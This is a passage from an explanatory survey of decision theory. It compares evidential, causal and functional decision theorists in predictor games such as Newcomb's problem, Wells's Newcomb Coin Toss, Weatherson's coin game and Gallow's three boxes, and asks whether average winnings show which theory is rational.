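After a thousand games, the evidentialist has lost about $700, with a standard deviation of only $28, and the causalist has gained about as much.

Ahmed and Price object that these averages cover the wrong population of acts. Wells explains the problem by separating the time before the announcement from the time after it. Before the announcement, the evidentialist expects bets on the Red Sox to do badly, and EDT recommends betting on the Yankees. Afterward, EDT recommends the Red Sox, and among people who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox do $1 better than those who bet on the Yankees. EDT therefore recommends the bet that she expects to do better both before and after the announcement.

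Schwarz thinks this defence assumes what it should prove, because it measures success by what the agent can expect given her evidence and her choice, which is EDT's standard. He says the causalist begs the question in the same way by sorting Newcomb players according to what is in the box. One difference favours the evidentialist, since the bettor knows what the predictor has announced, whereas a Newcomb player doesn't know what is in the box.

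Ahmed and Price also argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's work on when belief in backward causation is coherent. The perfect predictor makes the example hard to think about. If an evidentialist hears that she will lose her bet and the Yankees then win, a bet on the Yankees would have won, but the announcement would then have been false.

The causalist's $0.70 also depends on Arntzenius's assumption, made in a footnote, that the causalist has no beliefs about which bet he will choose. Suppose instead that he knows himself well and hears that he will lose. The Yankees will then win exactly when he bets on the Red Sox. He will prefer to bet on the Yankees only if he thinks their chance of winning is above 2/3, which means thinking he is less than 1/3 likely to bet on them. Once he expects to bet on the Yankees, he would rather bet on the Red Sox, as in Death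 in Damascus.

Wells adds an option to silence the predictor for a small fee before the series begins. The evidentialist pays because she would otherwise bet on the Red Sox every time. The causalist who knows himself also pays, because he can't be sure he will always bet on the Yankees. Both then bet on the Yankees and end up equally rich.

### Paying to avoid information

Wells's own example is designed to avoid these problems. It relies on the fact that an evidentialist may pay not to learn something. She wants both of Newcomb's boxes once she can see inside them, and a good predictor will have foreseen this. If the predictor is 90% accurate, she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. Even this fee can't leave her poorer on average than a causalist, because she will take one box and expect $900,000 before the fee, while he expects $101,000.

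In Wells's Newcomb Coin Toss, the evidentialist does end up poorer. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The player can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, so buying is $3,000 worse whatever is inside. After the coin toss, somebody predicts whether she will buy and sets a light:

- If the box contains the check and she is expected to take it for free, the light is on.
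- If it contains the invoice and she is expected to buy it, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, a second coin toss determines the light.

She can look at the light for nothing or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it. With a perfect predictor, an evidentialist who has looked values her options as follows:

| Light | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| On | +$3,000 | +$2,667 |
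| Off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on, buying is evidence that the predictor expected her to buy, and in that case an invoice would have turned the light off. Buying therefore makes her sure the box contains the check. If the light is off, taking the box for free makes her sure it contains the invoice. She therefore buys whether the light is on or off, although before looking she values buying at −$2,000 and taking the box for free at +$1,000. She can foresee this, so she pays the $2,000, takes the box for free and loses an average of $1,000 a month. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free either way and gains an average of $1,000.

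A coin flip determines whether the box contains a check before anyone makes a prediction, so both players find a check half the time. Wells concludes that the evidentialist is poorer because of her choices. Like Meacham, Wells doesn't accept her inability to bind herself as an excuse, since the causalist doesn't bind himself either and still does better.

Wells claims that there is a decision problem in which evidentialists end up poorer than causalists despite having the same opportunities for money. In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has found one. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each, though they typically have better opportunities. He also presents a different case in which causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists and end up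 poorer.

Part of Ahmed's complaint, as Weatherson reports it, is that comparing the evidentialist's first choice with the causalist's isn't a fair comparison, because they have different evidence about what will happen. At the first step, she knows that she will follow EDT later, and he knows that he will follow CDT. Weatherson replies that this would also rule out the original argument against CDT, because in Newcomb's problem the causalist expects an empty box and the evidentialist expects a full one. An evidentialist who uses Ahmed's complaint in this case has to explain why it doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem.

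In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a case in which an evidentialist pays even though he has no later choice to protect. Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin. They will free John if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that matches the coin 90% of the time, green for heads and red for tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red too. He then forgets the round, and he knows he will decide the same way each time he sees red.

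If John doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, the red light might be a second-round light that was bound to be red, so the chance is between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore recommends paying, if he cares enough about torture compared with a dollar. But the payment doesn't affect the coin. Over many repetitions, half of those who pay and half of those who refuse would be tortured, and those who pay would be $1.09 poorer on average.

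The case depends on a disputed view about evidence. Some philosophers hold that when John sees red now, he learns only that he sees red at least once. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that if those philosophers are right, paying wouldn't lower John's estimate of the risk, so EDT wouldn't recommend paying.

### Weatherson's coin and signals

In Weatherson's game, a player sees how a fair coin landed and publicly chooses Up or Down. A demon who can't see the coin then guesses how it landed. He wants to guess correctly, and he has already predicted what the player would do after heads and after tails. The game doesn't depend on players paying for ignorance or having different beliefs about their later choices.

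| Coin | Choice | Payoff if he guesses heads | Payoff if he guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone chooses Up, and the demon knows this. After tails, the player's payoff depends on what the demon expected her to choose after tails. If he expected Up, then Up gives him no information about the coin and Down surprises him, so in either case he guesses by tossing his own coin. Her expected payoff is then (40 + 28)/2 = 34 for Up and (0 + 44)/2 = 22 for Down. If he expected Down, he guesses heads when she chooses Up and tails when she chooses Down, so she gets 40 for Up and 44 for Down.

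| Choice after tails | He expected Up | He expected Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

Since the predictor is almost always right, an evidentialist compares 34 with 44 and chooses Down. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, for an average of 42.

Gallow's version of CDT compares the sums of the two rows. Up has 34 + 40 = 74 and Down has 22 + 44 = 66, so his follower always chooses Up. The demon learns nothing from this and guesses at random, which gives an average of

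(40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

Other causalists may do no better than the evidentialist. Weatherson notes that Arntzenius's theory agrees with EDT here. An orthodox causalist gains 12 by choosing Up rather than Down if the demon expected Up, and 4 by choosing Down rather than Up if the demon expected Down. He therefore chooses Down if he is more than 75% confident that the demon expected Down, and he too averages 42.

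The evidentialist gains 10 more than Gallow's follower after tails, but by choosing Down then, she makes Up a reliable signal of heads, so she gets only 40 after heads, while Gallow's follower averages 220. If the payoff of 400 is replaced with x, Gallow's follower averages (108 + x)/4 overall, which is more than the evidentialist's 42 only if x is above 60. At x = 60, their averages are equal because he gains 10 more than she does after heads and 10 less after tails. At x = 50, he averages 39.5 and the evidentialist is richer.

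Yet as long as x is positive, its size doesn't affect what either of them chooses. They disagree only about what to do after tails, when neither can win x. Weatherson concludes that the difference in average wealth can't show which of them chose correctly after tails.

### Gallow's three boxes

In a game Gallow published in 2021, the causalist is poorer again. The player takes box A, B or C and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one, going from C back to A. A reliable predictor has filled the boxes according to which one she expects the player to end up with:

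| Expected final box | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

Suppose a causalist takes A. If he will keep it, the predictor probably expected A, so B contains $100 more than A. If he will exchange it, the predictor probably expected B, and again B contains $100 more. Whatever he thinks he will do, exchanging seems to gain him $40 after the fee, so he exchanges. His new box contains $0, and he is $60 poorer. An evidentialist keeps her first box and breaks even.

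Schwarz imagines watching many repetitions and looking inside the boxes. The predictor expects evidentialists to take A and keep it, so their A contains $0. She expects causalists to take A and exchange it for B, so their A contains −$100. Schwarz infers that the game favours evidentialists from the start, much as Newcomb's problem does. At the second step, the causalist improves his result from −$100 to −$60 by exchanging, while the evidentialist passes up a chance to gain $40.

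This explains why the exchange was a good choice once the causalist had taken A, but it doesn't explain the whole loss. Schwarz acknowledges that, strictly speaking, the causalist doesn't have worse options at the first step, where both players face boxes worth $0, $100 and −$100. The causalist who went from A to B could have saved $60 by taking B straight away.

Gallow compares the loss to a tragedy of the commons, in which people who each act rationally produce a bad result together. Here the people are the player at different times. Schwarz objects that such tragedies can't arise among people who care only about their common total, and at both steps the player cares only about his total.

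### Changing the choice but not the prediction

For each game, we can ask what the poorer player would have gained by acting as the richer one does, with the predictions and everything else outside her control unchanged. This is the causalist's own test, and it gives:

| Game | Poorer player | Average gap | Average gain from acting differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 99% accuracy | Causalist | $979,000 | −$1,000 |
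| Adversarial Offer | Causalist | $0.25 | +$0.25 |
| Yankees versus Red Sox | Evidentialist | $1.40 | +$1.40 |
| Newcomb Coin Toss | Evidentialist | $2,000 | +$2,000 |
| Kidnappers' lights | Evidentialist | $1.09 | +$1.09 |
| Weatherson's game | Evidentialist | 85 | −2 |
| Gallow's boxes | Causalist | $60 | −$40 if he keeps his first box, +$60 if he takes his final box at once |

In Newcomb's problem and Weatherson's game, the gap in winnings comes entirely from unequal opportunities. An evidentialist who chose Up after tails while the demon still expected Down would get 40 instead of 44. She could therefore use Lewis's reply and say that the demon gave her worse odds after heads, unless she rejects that reply when two-boxers use it.

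The losses in the Newcomb Coin Toss and the kidnappers' case are the easiest to avoid, because the evidentialist would save money every time by refusing to pay. In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer would avoid a loss only on average by declining, because he would also give up his occasional gains. An evidentialist would reject the test for the Yankees game, because it leaves out what the bettor has just heard about her own bet.

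### Theories that evaluate whole policies

Weatherson thinks that long-run averages show which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start. But under both EDT and Gallow's theory, a player choosing after tails should consider only what can still happen, so supporters of these theories can't consistently appeal to the averages. Weatherson leaves open whether someone who rejects this way of evaluating choices could appeal to them.

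Functional decision theory is the main candidate. As Isaacs and Levinstein explain it, the agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different answer, and treats an accurate predictor's choice as depending on that answer. They stress that this differs from choosing an act because it is good news. A functional decision theorist takes one box in Newcomb's problem but doesn't pay the kidnappers, because no answer her procedure could give would affect the outcome of the coin toss.

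The value of x in Weatherson's game also matters to a player who evaluates whole strategies in advance. Before the toss, she compares 42 with (108 + x)/4 and plans to choose Up after tails only if x is above 60. In the Yankees game she plans to ignore the announcements, and in the Newcomb Coin Toss she plans to keep the $2,000 and take the box for free. If she can carry out these plans, she gets the higher average in each game. So, unlike an evidentialist, she can cite the averages without contradicting her own way of choosing.

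Sticking to such a plan can be hard to defend once the player knows more. Arntzenius imagines a Newcomb problem in which both boxes are transparent. Causalists and evidentialists take both and nearly always find the larger prize missing, while people who take only one box, even though they can see inside both, usually find it there. Arntzenius calls these one-boxers insane and says their wealth hardly makes them more rational. Functional decision theorists also take one box, and think doing so is rational. Schwarz argues that comparing the players' winnings proves nothing, because someone who sees a million and someone who sees an empty box face different choices.

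In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz also doubts that functional decision theorists always end up richer. Among people who see the same boxes, the causalist leaves with $1,000 more. Who ends up richer over a whole life depends on whom they meet, since somebody might punish functional decision theorists and reward causalists.

Schwarz gives another example that involves no punishment. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist and be miserable, so the theory recommends having them. A causalist in his position already exists whatever he decides, so he doesn't have children and has a much better life.
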